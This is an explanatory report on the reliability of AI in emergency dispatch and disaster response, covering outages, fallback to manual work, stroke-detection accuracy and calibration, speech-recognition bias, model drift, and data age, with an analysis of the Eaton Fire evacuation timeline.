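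The causes were procedural. Optus gave its contractor, Nokia, incorrect instructions, and Nokia's engineers chose a method that shut down equipment without first redirecting calls. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on Surfing Complexity, a blog about how complex systems fail, counts ten mistakes that the review attributes to engineers and objects to the review's focus on blame. The objection has some merit, because engineers will sometimes pick the wrong procedure, and a test call to Triple Zero straight after the upgrade could have revealed this mistake within minutes.

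Another Optus outage, on 11 September 2026, lasted 76 minutes (The Straits Times, *Australia vows to bolster resilience of telco networks after Optus outage*) and blocked 46 emergency calls (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026). That is about 36 blocked calls an hour, compared with roughly 32 an hour in the 2025 outage. The two outages affected different areas, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but the second seems to have blocked fewer calls mainly because it was shorter.

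### Backup routes and what they share

A second route for the same information can greatly reduce downtime. If two routes are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both will be down one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year.

Since 2025, FireOPS has received alarms by two routes, the radio page that sets off the siren at the fire station and the provincial server, which the platform checks every 10 seconds. Software removes duplicates, and volunteers get whichever alarm arrives first. If the station loses its connection to the central computers, its local equipment still shows alarms. Wallner and colleagues, who developed the platform and serve in the brigades, say that they have not yet measured how much the second route helps.

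The routes are not fully independent, because both start at the same dispatch centre, and alarms on volunteers' phones still depend on the central computers and the mobile network. The figure of 32 seconds therefore doesn't apply to the whole path from dispatcher to volunteer.

Telstra's mobile network failed in July 2026 after planned maintenance on the shared system that supplies the time to its equipment. Wrong date information spread through parts of the network, according to CNA's *Telstra CEO says external review finds network timing system caused July outage*. Telstra had not treated timing as critical, and gaps in the system's ownership and monitoring slowed the search for the cause. AI was not involved here either, but a speech recogniser and its backup could also fail together if they shared a clock, login service or cloud provider.

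Research gives centres little guidance on such failures. *Emergency Response Automation (ERA) as a Safety-Critical System* (Liu, Chu and Feng, 2026), a preprint that reviews 198 studies, found little stress-testing. It also found inadequate design for failure, both "fail-safe" (a broken system causes no harm) and "fail-operational" (its essential functions keep running).

### Working without the software

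The people using decision support should be the first to know when it fails. A dispatcher's screen could show whether the software is processing the current call, with a message such as "No AI advice on this call" when it isn't. The message should also appear if the caller's language is unsupported, because the dispatcher then has no AI advice, just as in an outage. Copenhagen's dispatchers would have seen this message on about a quarter of their calls.

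Staff then go back to working by hand. This changes little for a cardiac arrest alert, because the dispatcher was already asking the questions. Going back is much harder when a centre depends on software to reduce its workload. Suppose 30 non-emergency calls arrive each hour, an AI agent handles a third of them, and one operator takes the other 20 at an average of 2 minutes each. By the queueing formula used earlier for reviewers, callers wait 4 minutes on average. If the agent fails, all 30 calls go to the operator, who can handle no more than 30 an hour, and the queue keeps growing. The centre needs extra staff it can call in, or a rule for which calls can wait.

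Manual methods also need upkeep. During the Perg flood, firefighters looked up questions about pumps and hazardous materials in printed manuals or asked by radio. The FireOPS team has since built an AI assistant that searches about 27,000 documents, though it is not yet in regular use and nobody has evaluated how often it generates false information. If brigades adopt it and stop updating the paper manuals, they will have no reliable backup when it is unavailable.

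A centre can find such problems by switching the software off on purpose, first at a quiet time and later on a busy shift with extra staff ready. It should measure how long people take to notice, how long they take to switch to manual work and how many calls are delayed in the meantime. The rehearsal should include routine steps such as sending outage notices. Optus sent its notice to the wrong address, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*, and the communications minister said that she learned of the outage only the next day. Planned maintenance is a natural time to rehearse, because it triggered both the 2025 Optus outage and the Telstra one.

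After an outage, engineers should run test calls and discard any backlog before dispatchers see alerts again. Otherwise, alerts may appear for calls that ended an hour ago. Somebody also has to find the people whom the failure affected. After a telephone outage, this means ringing back callers who could not get through, which Australians call a welfare check. A Senate inquiry into eight Triple Zero failures between 2018 and July 2026 called the arrangements for these checks "fragmented", according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands*. After a failure of decision support, the centre can run the software on recordings of calls taken during the downtime. If it flags an emergency that the dispatcher missed, the dispatcher might have recognised that emergency had the software been working.

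### Generative AI in Nashville

Generative AI may fail in ways that an uptime figure doesn't capture. Some of the most detailed evidence from an emergency call centre comes from a training system in Nashville that had no access to live calls. Chen and Ma (2026) describe it in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*. Language models played callers over the telephone and helped to assess how trainees handled the calls. Over six months, 190 people used the system in 1,120 sessions. The logs contain 98,429 user events and 11,129 system events.

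Chen and Ma do not report an uptime figure, and uptime can't be calculated from the event counts because an event is not necessarily a fault. The amount of use was also small. The system recorded 5,244 minutes of audio, or about 87 hours, which a single call-taking position that is busy around the clock would reach in less than four days. A system with 99.9% availability would be down for about 5 minutes in 87 hours.

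Session completion rates don't measure uptime, because trainees could quit even when the system was working. Among trainees given hard scenarios, the completion rate rose from 76% to 89% after the developers changed the feedback to mention what trainees had done well.

The error reports are more informative. Staff checked them against recordings and logs and found that 28.24% described trainees' mistakes rather than system faults. One trainee complained of getting no credit for verifying an address, but had only asked for it and moved on. Chen and Ma conclude that quality staff should check reports before developers change anything. That is sensible, but about 72% of reports were not attributed to trainees' mistakes, and the paper doesn't say how many of those were genuine faults. A live centre would be unwise to assume that a dispatcher who reports a missing alert is mistaken.

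In an early experiment, researchers asked a language model, Llama 3.2, to assess calls from a transcript and a set of rules. It solved 78% of tasks when the combined text was 1,800 tokens (words or parts of words) long, but only 42% at 3,000 tokens, a drop that no uptime monitor would detect. The researchers then limited language models to narrow questions, such as whether the call-taker had asked for the address, and used fixed logic to check the order and timing of the steps. On 1,244 real calls, this version agreed with experts 94.3% to 95.9% of the time, compared with 87.8% for the best version that used only a language model.

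## Measuring accuracy

### What counts as the right answer

Researchers measure accuracy by comparing the system's advice with a reference standard, which is whatever they have agreed to count as the truth. For example, when a caller says that her husband is confused and can't lift his arm, nobody on the line knows whether he is having a stroke, but a hospital scan may settle the question hours later. The choice of standard can change the measured accuracy a great deal.

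*Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) reports that call-takers in Norway had a measured sensitivity to stroke of 63.4% when researchers counted only the codes the call-takers had entered, and 76.8% when researchers also counted other signs that the call-taker had suspected a stroke. A model with 70% sensitivity would therefore be more sensitive than the call-takers by the first measure but less sensitive by the second.

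A harder problem is that the response can change the outcome. Suppose a man gets a top-priority ambulance, the crew treats him quickly and he goes home well the next day. Judged by his outcome, the call looks like over-triage. If the reference standard is instead whether the crew drove to hospital with lights and sirens, a high priority may influence the crew's decision and so look correct even when it was too high.

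The Swedish model for choosing between waiting patients learned from outcomes that depend on staff decisions, including treatment by the crew and admission to hospital. Spangler and colleagues therefore judged it by the National Early Warning Score, which uses vital signs that precede those decisions. This also avoided favouring the model over dispatchers who had a different idea of need. The score still isn't wholly independent of the response, because crews reach the lower-priority patient later. If that patient gets worse in the meantime, the dispatcher's choice may count as wrong even though both patients were equally ill when it was made. Both arms of the trial had this problem, so it matters more for the percentages in each arm than for the comparison between arms.

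Reference standards also have gaps. Ambulance crews' records lacked a pulse for 11.0% of the Swedish patients and a temperature for 14.2%, partly because some patients never travelled by ambulance. Hospital records reduced the gaps to less than 5%. A centre that checks its advice only against ambulance records will know least about the callers it didn't send an ambulance to, who may include some of the worst cases of under-triage.

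### Weighing missed emergencies against false alarms

A model can be more accurate than specialists overall but still be more dangerous. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Wang and colleagues in which a model set the right priority for 60.8% of cases, compared with 47.6% for call-centre specialists. The model over-triaged 31.1% of cases and the specialists 45.7%, but the model under-triaged 8.1% and the specialists 6.7%. Per 1,000 cases, the model would therefore over-triage 146 fewer than the specialists and under-triage 14 more. A service should prefer the model only if it considers one case of under-triage less harmful than about 10 cases of over-triage (146 ÷ 14).

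The same reasoning gives a threshold for alerts. Let *M* be the harm from missing an emergency, *F* the harm from a false alert and *p* the probability that the caller has the emergency. Staying silent costs *p* × *M* on average, and raising an alert costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. The software should therefore raise an alert when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*).

If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is 19 times as bad, it is 5%.

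*F* depends on what a false alert triggers, such as another question or an ambulance. For stroke, *M* is mostly the loss of early treatment. Iversen and colleagues cite estimates that one patient improves by a level on a standard disability scale for every 3.1 who get a clot-dissolving drug within 90 minutes, or for every 2.6 who have their clot removed. But if call-takers already recognise three quarters of strokes, and the model detects those strokes and the rest at the same rate, only one in four of its correct alerts is for a stroke the call-taker would have missed.

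*M* and *F* are judgements about patients and crews, and testing the software cannot determine them. The service should therefore make these judgements itself rather than accept the vendor's threshold.

### A stroke model in Bergen

Iversen and colleagues developed a model to detect stroke in calls to the emergency medical centre in Bergen, which serves about 470,000 people and handles about 56,000 medical emergency calls a year. One part of the model transcribes the call and estimates the likelihood of stroke from the words. The other part estimates it from the patient's hospital history and prescriptions, which the centre could look up during a call because it already asks for the patient's national identity number. The model then combines the two estimates.

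The researchers tested it on 2,980 patients, of whom 684 had a stroke. It flagged 551 of the strokes and missed 133. It also flagged 468 of the 2,296 patients without a stroke. Its sensitivity was 80.6% (rounded up to 81.0% in the paper's abstract) and its specificity was 79.6%.

Strokes made up 23% of this sample because the researchers had deliberately collected them. The table shows what the same sensitivity and specificity would mean for a year of Bergen's calls if strokes were 1% of them. The right-hand column is an illustration, not a result of the study.

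| | Study sample | Illustration: strokes are 1% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls | 2,980 | 56,000 |
| Strokes | 684 | 560 |
| Correct alerts | 551 | 451 |
| Missed strokes | 133 | 109 |
| False alerts | 468 | 11,300 |
| Positive predictive value | 54% | 4% |

If 1% of calls involved a stroke, call-takers would get about 31 false alerts a day and roughly one correct one. The true share is probably a little lower, which would make the model's alerts less reliable. In 2018 and 2019, the centre was the first to assess 831 of the stroke patients in the study, or about 0.7% of two years' calls. Iversen and colleagues acknowledge that their sample inflates the positive predictive value.

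They also flagged every call with a score above 0.5 and left tuning this threshold for later work, so 80.6% and 79.6% are the model's results at that threshold, not necessarily its best.

A less obvious weakness is that 355 of the 684 stroke calls came from 2019, while every call without a stroke came from 2022. Any difference between the two years' calls could have helped the model identify strokes. For example, a caller who mentions a Covid test must be calling in 2022, which makes a stroke less likely in this sample for non-medical reasons. The centre's procedures did not change between those years, but the topics callers mentioned may have. Comparing the model's specificity with its sensitivity on the 2022 strokes alone would show whether this matters.

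The most direct test of the model's usefulness covered only 14 strokes, all of which call-takers had missed. The model detected 9 of them, but with so few cases, the true share could be anywhere from 35% to 87%. When it used only the words of the call, it detected 6. In another 41 calls, the call-taker had wrongly suspected a stroke, and the model also wrongly identified a stroke in 32 of them.

Iversen and colleagues suggest that their model may do better than a Danish model that used only call audio. The Danish model had a sensitivity of 63.0% and a positive predictive value of 24.9% across more than 340,000 incidents. A fair comparison of the two models would need equivalent thresholds and a similar share of strokes in both samples. The researchers sensibly declined to compare their model with Bergen's call-takers until they can measure both by the same method.

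### Whether a 20% risk means 20%

When software shows a probability instead of an alert, calibration is how closely the probabilities match what happens. If 200 callers each have a predicted stroke risk of 20%, about 40 of them should have had a stroke, though anything from 29 to 51 could be due to chance. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. For example, halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would make them all too low without changing the ranking.

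The Bergen model shows how easily this can happen. Suppose its scores were perfectly calibrated in the study sample, where 23% of patients had a stroke. In a centre where strokes are 1% of calls, the scores would be far too high. The correction uses odds, which are *p* ÷ (1 − *p*):

true odds = odds from the score × (odds of stroke among the centre's calls ÷ odds of stroke in the sample).

The odds of stroke are 1 ÷ 99 = 0.0101 in the centre and 684 ÷ 2,296 = 0.298 in the sample, so the correction multiplies the odds by 0.034.

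| Score from the model | True risk if strokes are 1% of calls |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 12% |

A call-taker who saw "80%" on the screen would be badly misled. After the correction, the 0.5 threshold would flag anyone with a risk above 3.3% in ordinary use. This suits a service that considers a miss about 30 times as bad as a false alert, although a 0.5 threshold appears to treat the two as equally bad. These figures are only illustrative, because the paper does not report whether the model was calibrated even in its own sample.

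In a related check in Sweden, Spangler and colleagues tested whether a patient's age, sex or type of complaint helped to predict the early warning score after accounting for the model's risk score. If it did, the model was rating that group too high or too low. Age and sex made no significant difference, but two of the 41 complaint types, fever and difficulty breathing, did. Chance alone would produce about two such results, but these two are plausibly real because temperature and breathing rate are part of the early warning score.

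### Testing a model on somebody else's calls

Iversen and colleagues used three-fold cross-validation. They split the patients into three groups, trained the model on two and tested it on the third, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. This method shows whether a model has merely memorised its training cases, but not whether it depends on something peculiar to Bergen, such as the local dialect or the hospital's record-keeping.

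Researchers need external validation, which means testing the finished model on data from another centre or population, or on a separately collected set. Lee and colleagues looked for it in their September 2026 review of 18 studies, which included the two dispatch trials and 11 studies that developed a model and tested it on past data from the same source. None of the 11 reported independent external validation or assessed calibration, and the reviewers rated all of them at high risk of bias.

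Some published accuracy figures deserve little weight for other reasons. One model got 19 of 20 test cases right (95%), but with so few cases its true accuracy could be as low as 75%. Another scored 92.3% at choosing ambulance routes, but Lee and colleagues could not tell what counted as a correct route. A third was right 75.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for dispatchers.

The review excluded conference papers and preprints, where much AI research first appears, and only one reviewer rated the risk of bias. Its 18 studies also leave out the Norwegian and Danish stroke models, although journals published both during the period it covers. It may therefore have missed an external validation, but its count of 11 failures out of 11 still reflects the usual practice.

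Testing a model on new calls at the same centre is easier, and the Swedish trial did this. A simulation on past patients had suggested that the model would pick the patient with the highest early warning score 70.3% of the time, and in the trial it did so 72.2% of the time. Spangler and colleagues also compared the model's C-index before and during the trial. The C-index is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who has the outcome than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It ranged from a modest 0.583 to 0.746 across the outcomes, but it did not fall systematically when the model was used on new patients. When a second centre joined, the researchers retrained the model before using it there, so the trial doesn't show how the old version would have performed at that centre.

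### Callers whom the software understands less well

A single accuracy figure can hide much worse performance for one group. Suppose a model detects 800 of 1,000 strokes, a sensitivity of 80%. It might detect 756 of 900 (84%) among people who speak the majority language, but only 44 of 100 (44%) among everyone else.

Speech recognition is a likely source of such gaps. The usual measure is the word error rate, which *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) defines as

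word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*,

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words that the software substitutes, deletes and inserts, and *N* is the number of words the person actually said. The measure treats all words alike. If a caller says "he fell down in the kitchen and he is not breathing", turning "kitchen" into "chicken" is one error in 11 words, or 9%. So is leaving out "not".

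*Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) compared 12 speech recognisers on recorded conversations and found that, in some cases, errors in the description of symptoms were common even though the overall word error rate was low. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a review of clinical dictation and conversation, reports that Google and Amazon systems got sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" wrong more than 90% of the time. In an emergency call, "uh-uh" may be the whole answer to "Is he breathing?" The same review found that commercial systems mistranscribed or invented filler words more often for Black speakers.

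There is less evidence from emergency calls themselves. In one study that Lee and colleagues describe, the best of three recognisers had a word error rate of 42% on call audio. In another, which used simulated French calls, the rate was 35.8% for Whisper, a widely used recogniser from OpenAI, and 16.1% for a system that the researchers had trained on similar calls. Yet two versions of Whisper did best among the 12 recognisers on the recorded conversations, so a centre can't choose a recogniser from a ranking made with other recordings.

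Moser, Stanic and Sariyar (2025), in *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues*, suggest a way to test how well speech-to-text handles noise. They took 99 invented German dialogues and added four kinds of background sound, such as traffic and the inside of an ambulance, each at five volumes. They knew every word in the resulting 1,980 recordings. They also counted errors in medical words separately, and a centre should do the same for "not", "breathing" and street names.

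In Bergen, difficulty speaking was the only stroke symptom that significantly raised the odds that the centre handled the patient well, probably because call-takers can hear it. The model's language part reads a transcript, so it can pick up slurred speech only if someone mentions it or the speech recogniser garbles the words. A recogniser that transcribed slurred speech correctly would remove the garbled words as a clue.

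Measuring accuracy by group requires enough cases in each group. If a centre has recordings of 20 strokes among Polish speakers and the software flags 16, the sensitivity is 80%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Centres may have to pool their calls to get useful results for small groups. Groups that the developers left out need particular care. The Bergen sample contained nobody under 18 and no calls about pregnancy or psychiatric illness, because the ethics committee recommended excluding them. Tourists are also a problem because they have no Norwegian medical history for the model to use.

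### Tests on simulated callers

Simulation avoids some of these difficulties. Researchers write the cases, so they know the right answers, and they can produce as many rare emergencies as they like without putting patients at risk.

*DispatchMAS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to play both caller and dispatcher in 100 simulated emergency calls based on 50 hospital records. Four physicians rated the transcripts. The dispatcher contacted the right additional services in 94% of calls, told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97% and gave advice in 91%.

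Li and colleagues kept the cases the same and changed how the dispatcher asked questions. This is useful because no real centre could run the same emergency twice to compare two scripts. Asking one question at a time worked better than asking several at once. They also made some callers resist the questions, which slowed the calls and made it harder for caller and dispatcher to cooperate.

The 94% is much weaker evidence about real calls. Every caller gave the same address, 123 Main Street, so the study could not test one of the hardest parts of the job. The calls had no background noise and were all in English. To simulate limited English, the study instructed the model to use short phrases and make mistakes. It found no significant difference in 40 calls of each kind, which is poor evidence that real callers with little English would be safe. Li and colleagues did not measure how often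 the model made things up. They estimated response times, such as 1.8 seconds in life-threatening cases, from the number of turns in the conversation rather than measuring them.

The simulated caller and dispatcher also ran on the same model, and the researchers calibrated both with the same five real transcripts. The caller may therefore describe symptoms in terms that the dispatcher readily recognizes. The reference standard was also partly a matter of opinion, because the physicians differed significantly on whether the dispatcher had contacted the right services.

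Agreement with experts is related to accuracy and easily mistaken for it. Lee and colleagues report a study in which GPT-4o Mini agreed with paramedics on 76.5% of written scenarios. Agreement was 93.8% on the scenarios where the paramedics were unanimous, but those were the easy cases. Simulation is a good way to find faults before a system goes live. A system that fails with simulated callers should not be tried with real ones, but passing doesn't show that it will cope with them.

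### The claim that AI beats people by 39%

*Structured AI Decision-Making in Disaster Management* (Dcruz, Zolotas and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Cranfield University, reports that its AI system was 38.93% more accurate than human operators with experience of disasters. The journal version repeats the figure in its conclusions.

The system was right 88% of the time and the people 63.34%, a difference of about 25 percentage points. In relative terms, the system's accuracy was 38.93% higher.

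The people were 61 volunteers for an online survey, whom the researchers found through social media and personal contacts. Twelve had a formal role in disaster management, 30 had volunteered in relief work and 19 were disaster victims. None of them had to send help anywhere. Each "scenario" consisted of five labelling questions:

- Is this tweet, with its picture, informative about a disaster?
- Which kind of humanitarian need does it concern?
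- Does it show severe damage, or little or none?
- Does this satellite image show major damage or none?
- Does this drone image show a destroyed building or an undamaged one?

The software drew the material for each question at random, so the five didn't describe one unfolding disaster.

An answer was correct if it matched the label in the dataset, and some of these labels are odd. The researchers merged categories to simplify training, so a building with minor damage was labeled "major damage" in a satellite image and "no damage" in a drone image. Someone experienced in inspecting damaged houses would have no way to guess this, but the AI had learned from tens of thousands of examples labeled this way. The researchers also acknowledge that the crowdsourced labels on the tweets are unreliable.

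Most of the 25-point lead does not come from the decision-making framework that the paper proposes. A simple benchmark that always chose the label the image and text classifiers scored highest was right 82.01% of the time, which accounts for about 19 of those points.

The paper's other headline figure, 60.94% greater stability than the benchmark, looks like an artefact of the calculation. It comes from standard deviations of 0.3841 for the benchmark and 0.15 for the new system. Single answers that are right 82.01% of the time have a standard deviation of √(0.8201 × 0.1799) = 0.3841, exactly the benchmark's figure. Averages of five answers that are each right 88% of the time have a standard deviation of √(0.88 × 0.12 ÷ 5) = 0.145, close to the new system's 0.15. The calculation therefore seems to compare single answers with averages of about five, which vary less.

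The paper's mean score also conflicts with its count of perfect scores. The paper reports that the system got a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 scenarios. Even if every other scenario got the lowest possible score, −5, the mean would be at least 4.6, but the paper gives 1.4.

Software may well sort thousands of images faster and more consistently than people. But the study's participants saw no AI advice, so the study can't show whether advice would have helped them, and it doesn't support handing disaster decisions to software. A fair test would give experienced emergency managers a decision they make in their work, with and without the software, and compare both results with what inspectors later found on the ground.

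### When a model becomes less accurate

A model that was accurate last year may no longer be accurate now, a problem called drift. A new wave of flu changes who calls, a new form changes what nurses write down, and a new protocol changes which questions they ask. The software can also cause drift. If an alert leads call-takers to write "possible stroke" in their notes and developers later train the model on those notes, it will partly learn from its own alerts.

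The Swedish researchers expected drift, and during the trial a monitoring committee tracked how well the model's risk scores matched the patients' later early warning scores, without looking at which arm the patients were in. The committee suspected a decline once, and the researchers retrained the model on newer data on 1 December 2021. They updated it again on 1 June 2024, when the second centre joined. Each update changed only the data, but the trial's result is still an average over three versions of the model.

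Spangler and colleagues found no steady decline between updates. The correlation between the two scores, which would be 1 if they ranked patients identically, changed by about 0.00 a month, with a confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.01. This is somewhat reassuring, but the interval includes a loss of 0.01 a month, which would add up to 0.3 over the 30 months between the two updates.

Accuracy is slow to monitor because diagnoses arrive late and serious emergencies are rare. Each month, Bergen's centre made the first assessment of about 35 of the study's stroke patients. If a model's sensitivity fell from 80% to 70%, the model would flag about 24 of them instead of 28, a difference that could easily happen by chance. The centre would need about three months of stroke cases to be reasonably sure of the change, plus time to collect the diagnoses.

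Alert rates give a faster warning. In the illustration with 1% strokes, the Bergen model would flag 21% of calls, or about 225 a week. If the share rose to 25%, the centre would see about 268 alerts a week, well outside the normal range. That would be a reason to review a sample of recordings, since the rise could come from more strokes or a new group of callers rather than a less accurate model. Centres can monitor inputs in the same way, such as the share of calls in each language and the number of empty fields.

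Lee and colleagues recommend recalibrating models periodically and tracking versions. Before a retrained model goes live, the centre should test it on a fixed set of old calls with known outcomes and compare its results for each group of callers with those of the current version. Retraining on more recent data can improve average accuracy but reduce accuracy for a group that has become less common among callers.

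## Measuring the age of the data

A model that has not drifted can still give bad advice if its input data is old. For example, the software may recommend an ambulance listed as free when the crew picked up another patient two minutes ago but has not yet pressed the button to report it.

### Four times for one flooded road

Suppose a river floods a road at 2:00 p.m. A police officer finds the water at 2:20, the control room logs the officer's report at 2:25, and the dispatcher's map shows the closure at 2:30. The event, the measurement, the receipt and the display happen at different times. If the dispatcher looks at the map at 2:50, the data are 30 minutes old, because their age is counted from the measurement at 2:20. A label reading "updated 2:30" would make them look 20 minutes old.

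Researchers who study communication networks call this quantity the age of information. Yates, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Age of Information*, define it as

age at time *t* = *t* − *u*(*t*),

where *u*(*t*) is the timestamp of the freshest update received by time *t*. The freshest update is not always the last to arrive. If a weak signal holds up one position report until after a later one has come in, the software should keep the later position.

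The age of the data is also the longest time a change could have gone unseen. At 2:10 p.m., the newest data about the road might be a patrol's report from 1:50 that it was clear. The data are only 20 minutes old, but the map is wrong because the flood came after the report.

Software can replace the time of measurement with the time of receipt. A reading that is resent every minute will then never look more than a minute old. The copied departure times in the Perg flood records show that this kind of mistake happens. Barr and colleagues list data provenance, a record of where data came from and how they have changed, among the technologies that could help emergency managers use AI. To show dispatchers how old a reading is, this record must carry the original measurement time through to their screens.

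### Mean and maximum age

Suppose a source sends an update every *T* seconds and each update takes *d* seconds to arrive. The age is *d* when an update arrives, then grows by one second every second until it reaches *d* + *T*, just before the next one. Because it grows steadily,

mean age = *d* + *T* ÷ 2

maximum age = *d* + *T*.

If an ambulance reports its position every 30 seconds with a 5-second delay, the position on the screen is 20 seconds old on average and 35 seconds old at most. At 50 km/h, the ambulance travels about 280 metres in 20 seconds and 490 metres in 35. In a town, that rarely matters much. On a motorway, the ambulance could already have passed the last exit before the patient. If the ambulance is parked, the age makes no difference.

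Real updates are less regular. Yates and colleagues give a general formula, which simplifies to the following if the delay is constant:

mean age = *d* + mean of the squared intervals ÷ (2 × mean interval).

If the ambulance's reports alternate between 10 and 50 seconds apart, the mean interval is still 30 seconds, but the mean of the squared intervals is (100 + 2,500) ÷ 2 = 1,300. The mean age is therefore 5 + 1,300 ÷ 60, or about 27 seconds, and the maximum is 55 seconds. The long gaps contribute most to the mean age because a dispatcher who looks at a random moment has a five in six chance of looking during one of them.

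A vendor's average reporting interval is therefore not enough to judge a system. Costa, Codreanu and Ephremides (2015), in *On The Age Of Information In Status Update Systems With Packet Management*, proposed peak age, the age of the data just before each update arrives. A centre that wants a safety limit should look at the highest peaks.

Yates and colleagues explain that sending updates more often can make the data older, because updates queue up on an overloaded link. Suppose 40 ambulances share a radio channel that takes 1 second to carry each report. If each ambulance reports every 30 seconds, they send 80 reports a minute, but the channel can carry only 60. After half an hour, 600 reports are waiting and a new one takes 10 minutes to arrive. If each ambulance reports once a minute instead, the channel can carry them all, and the mean age of the data is little more than half a minute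 if the reports are evenly spaced.

Costa and colleagues analyse another remedy, which is to discard some updates before sending them. A dispatch centre does not need an ambulance's position from nine minutes ago if a newer one is waiting in the same queue. Yates and Kaul (2016), in *The Age of Information*, worked out which combinations of average ages are possible when several sources share a system. Their result implies that a centre may have to accept older status messages to get fresher vehicle positions. All these results come from mathematical models of queues, so a centre should still measure ages on its own network, preferably during a storm.

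### A limit for each input

A centre can work out an age limit from how fast something changes and how large an error the decision can bear:

age limit = largest tolerable error ÷ speed of change.

Each input needs its own limit on age. For ambulance locations, if a dispatcher can tolerate an error of 500 metres and ambulances drive at 50 km/h, the limit is 36 seconds, so the ambulance whose location data was at most 35 seconds old just passes. At 100 km/h, the limit falls to 18 seconds and the same ambulance fails.

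| Input | A change that could make the advice wrong | What the limit should depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle positions | An ambulance passes its exit | Speed of the vehicle |
| Hospital capacity | The last free bed fills | Free beds and rate of arrivals |
| Road closures | A bridge closes or reopens | How often somebody confirms the closure |
| Fire perimeters | The fire crosses a ridge | Wind, slope and fuel |
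| Satellite images | Floodwater rises after the image | Whether the damage can still change |
| Written protocols | A new edition replaces the old one | Whether the edition is still in force |

For hospital capacity, the age limit for the data depends on how many beds are free. Suppose an emergency department has 3 free beds, patients arrive at random at an average of 6 per hour, and nobody leaves. The chance that the beds have filled is 19% after 15 minutes and 58% after 30. If the department had 30 free beds, the count would still be useful an hour later.

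Road closures rarely change, so a long gap between updates can mean that nothing has happened or that the feed has failed. The source should therefore send a "still closed" message at regular intervals. How long a satellite image stays useful depends on what it shows and on the type of disaster. A two-day-old image can still guide search teams after a hurricane, because collapsed houses stay collapsed. After an earthquake, however, an aftershock may have brought down houses that the image shows standing. Images of floodwater can be out of date within hours.

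Protocols need a different test. When a language model answers a dispatcher's question by retrieving a written procedure, the document's age doesn't show whether it is still in force, since a procedure may stay valid for five years or be withdrawn within a month. The software should compare its copy with the official list of current editions and record when it last did so. This check doesn't help if the official edition is itself out of date. A summary by LA County (2025) of an outside review of the January 2025 wildfires lists "outdated, unclear and contradictory" evacuation policies among the findings. A model that quoted those policies word for word would have misled people even though it passed every check on its retrieval.

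Yates and colleagues also note that the harm from old data need not grow in proportion to its age. In some systems the error levels off, and in others it grows exponentially. A bed count from this morning may already be no better than a guess based on the usual pattern for the hour, in which case another hour's delay makes it no worse. A wind-driven fire can spread past its last known edge at an increasing rate.

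Inputs can also disagree because they come from different moments. If an ambulance's position is 10 seconds old but its status is 5 minutes old, the map may show the ambulance as free and beside the patient even though it took another job 2 minutes ago. Yates and colleagues note that the designers of real-time databases used the age of data to ensure that a calculation combined measurements from about the same time.

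### From a satellite request to a damage map

The age of the data in a satellite map is the time since the satellite took the image. An agency can also measure the time from tasking, when it asks an operator to photograph a place, to delivery of the map. Suppose an emergency manager requests an image at 9:00 a.m. and the satellite next passes over the town at 9:00 p.m. The operator has the image ready by 1:00 a.m., and analysts finish marking collapsed buildings at 7:00 a.m. The time from tasking to map is 22 hours, but when a search team opens the map at 10:00 a.m., its data are 13 hours old.

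The 12-hour wait for the satellite delays the map but does not make its data older. Cloud may force the operator to wait for another pass, which has the same effect. Software that marks buildings faster could shorten only the six hours of analysis. An agency should report both the delay and the age of the data, because a manager needs the delay to decide whether to send scouts instead of waiting, and the age to decide how far to trust the map.

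Delivery can also take longer than analysis, as it did with the drone images after Hurricanes Debby and Helene. During a fire near Los Angeles in January 2025, satellites produced heat maps throughout the night, but the commanders did not have them.

### What commanders knew during the Eaton Fire

The Eaton Fire started at about 6:15 p.m. on 7 January 2025 in the mountains above Altadena, California. According to LAist, 18 of the 19 deaths occurred west of Lake Avenue, where evacuation orders did not go out until 3:25 the next morning. Readers can reconstruct the delays from the timeline in Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026).

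High winds grounded the aircraft that commanders normally use to see where a fire is going. Citygate Associates wrote that flying ended at 6:45 p.m., although their timeline also includes a helicopter coordinator's report of a strong push to the east at 6:54. By 7:55 p.m., evacuation orders and warnings covered the area as far west as Lake Avenue. The commanders considered this a large buffer. The fire was spreading east, as another fire had in 1993.

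Measurements that could have changed their minds did not reach them. Starting at 11:20 p.m., the wind in Rubio Canyon, above Altadena, turned until it blew in line with the canyon, and weather stations recorded the change. FireGuard, a National Guard programme, uses satellite images to make a heat map of a fire every 15 to 45 minutes. Its maps showed the fire at the top of the ridge above Rubio Canyon at 1:07 a.m. and moving down into the canyon at 1:34.

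The commanders learned of the westward spread from radio traffic at 2:18 a.m. If the 1:34 map had reached them instantly, they would have known 44 minutes sooner. The real gain would have been smaller, because a heat map takes time to make and send, and somebody at the command post would have had to notice what it showed.

By 2:18 a.m., the helicopter coordinator's report was 7 hours and 24 minutes old. A single figure for the age of the fire data would still have looked excellent, because between 1:00 and 2:00 a.m. a new request for help at a particular address came in about every 2 minutes. The commanders had fresh data about burning houses but almost none about the slopes above them. A centre should measure age separately for each area as well as for each input.

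The next table starts with the first building fire west of Lake Avenue that investigators could verify, according to LA County's synopsis of the outside review. Some of the times are approximate.

| Stage | Times | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First verified building fire in the west until commanders recognised the threat | 12:55 to 2:18 a.m. | 83 |
| Choosing the evacuation zones and passing them on | 2:18 to 3:00 a.m. | 42 |
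| Preparing and sending the orders | 3:00 to 3:25 a.m. | 25 |
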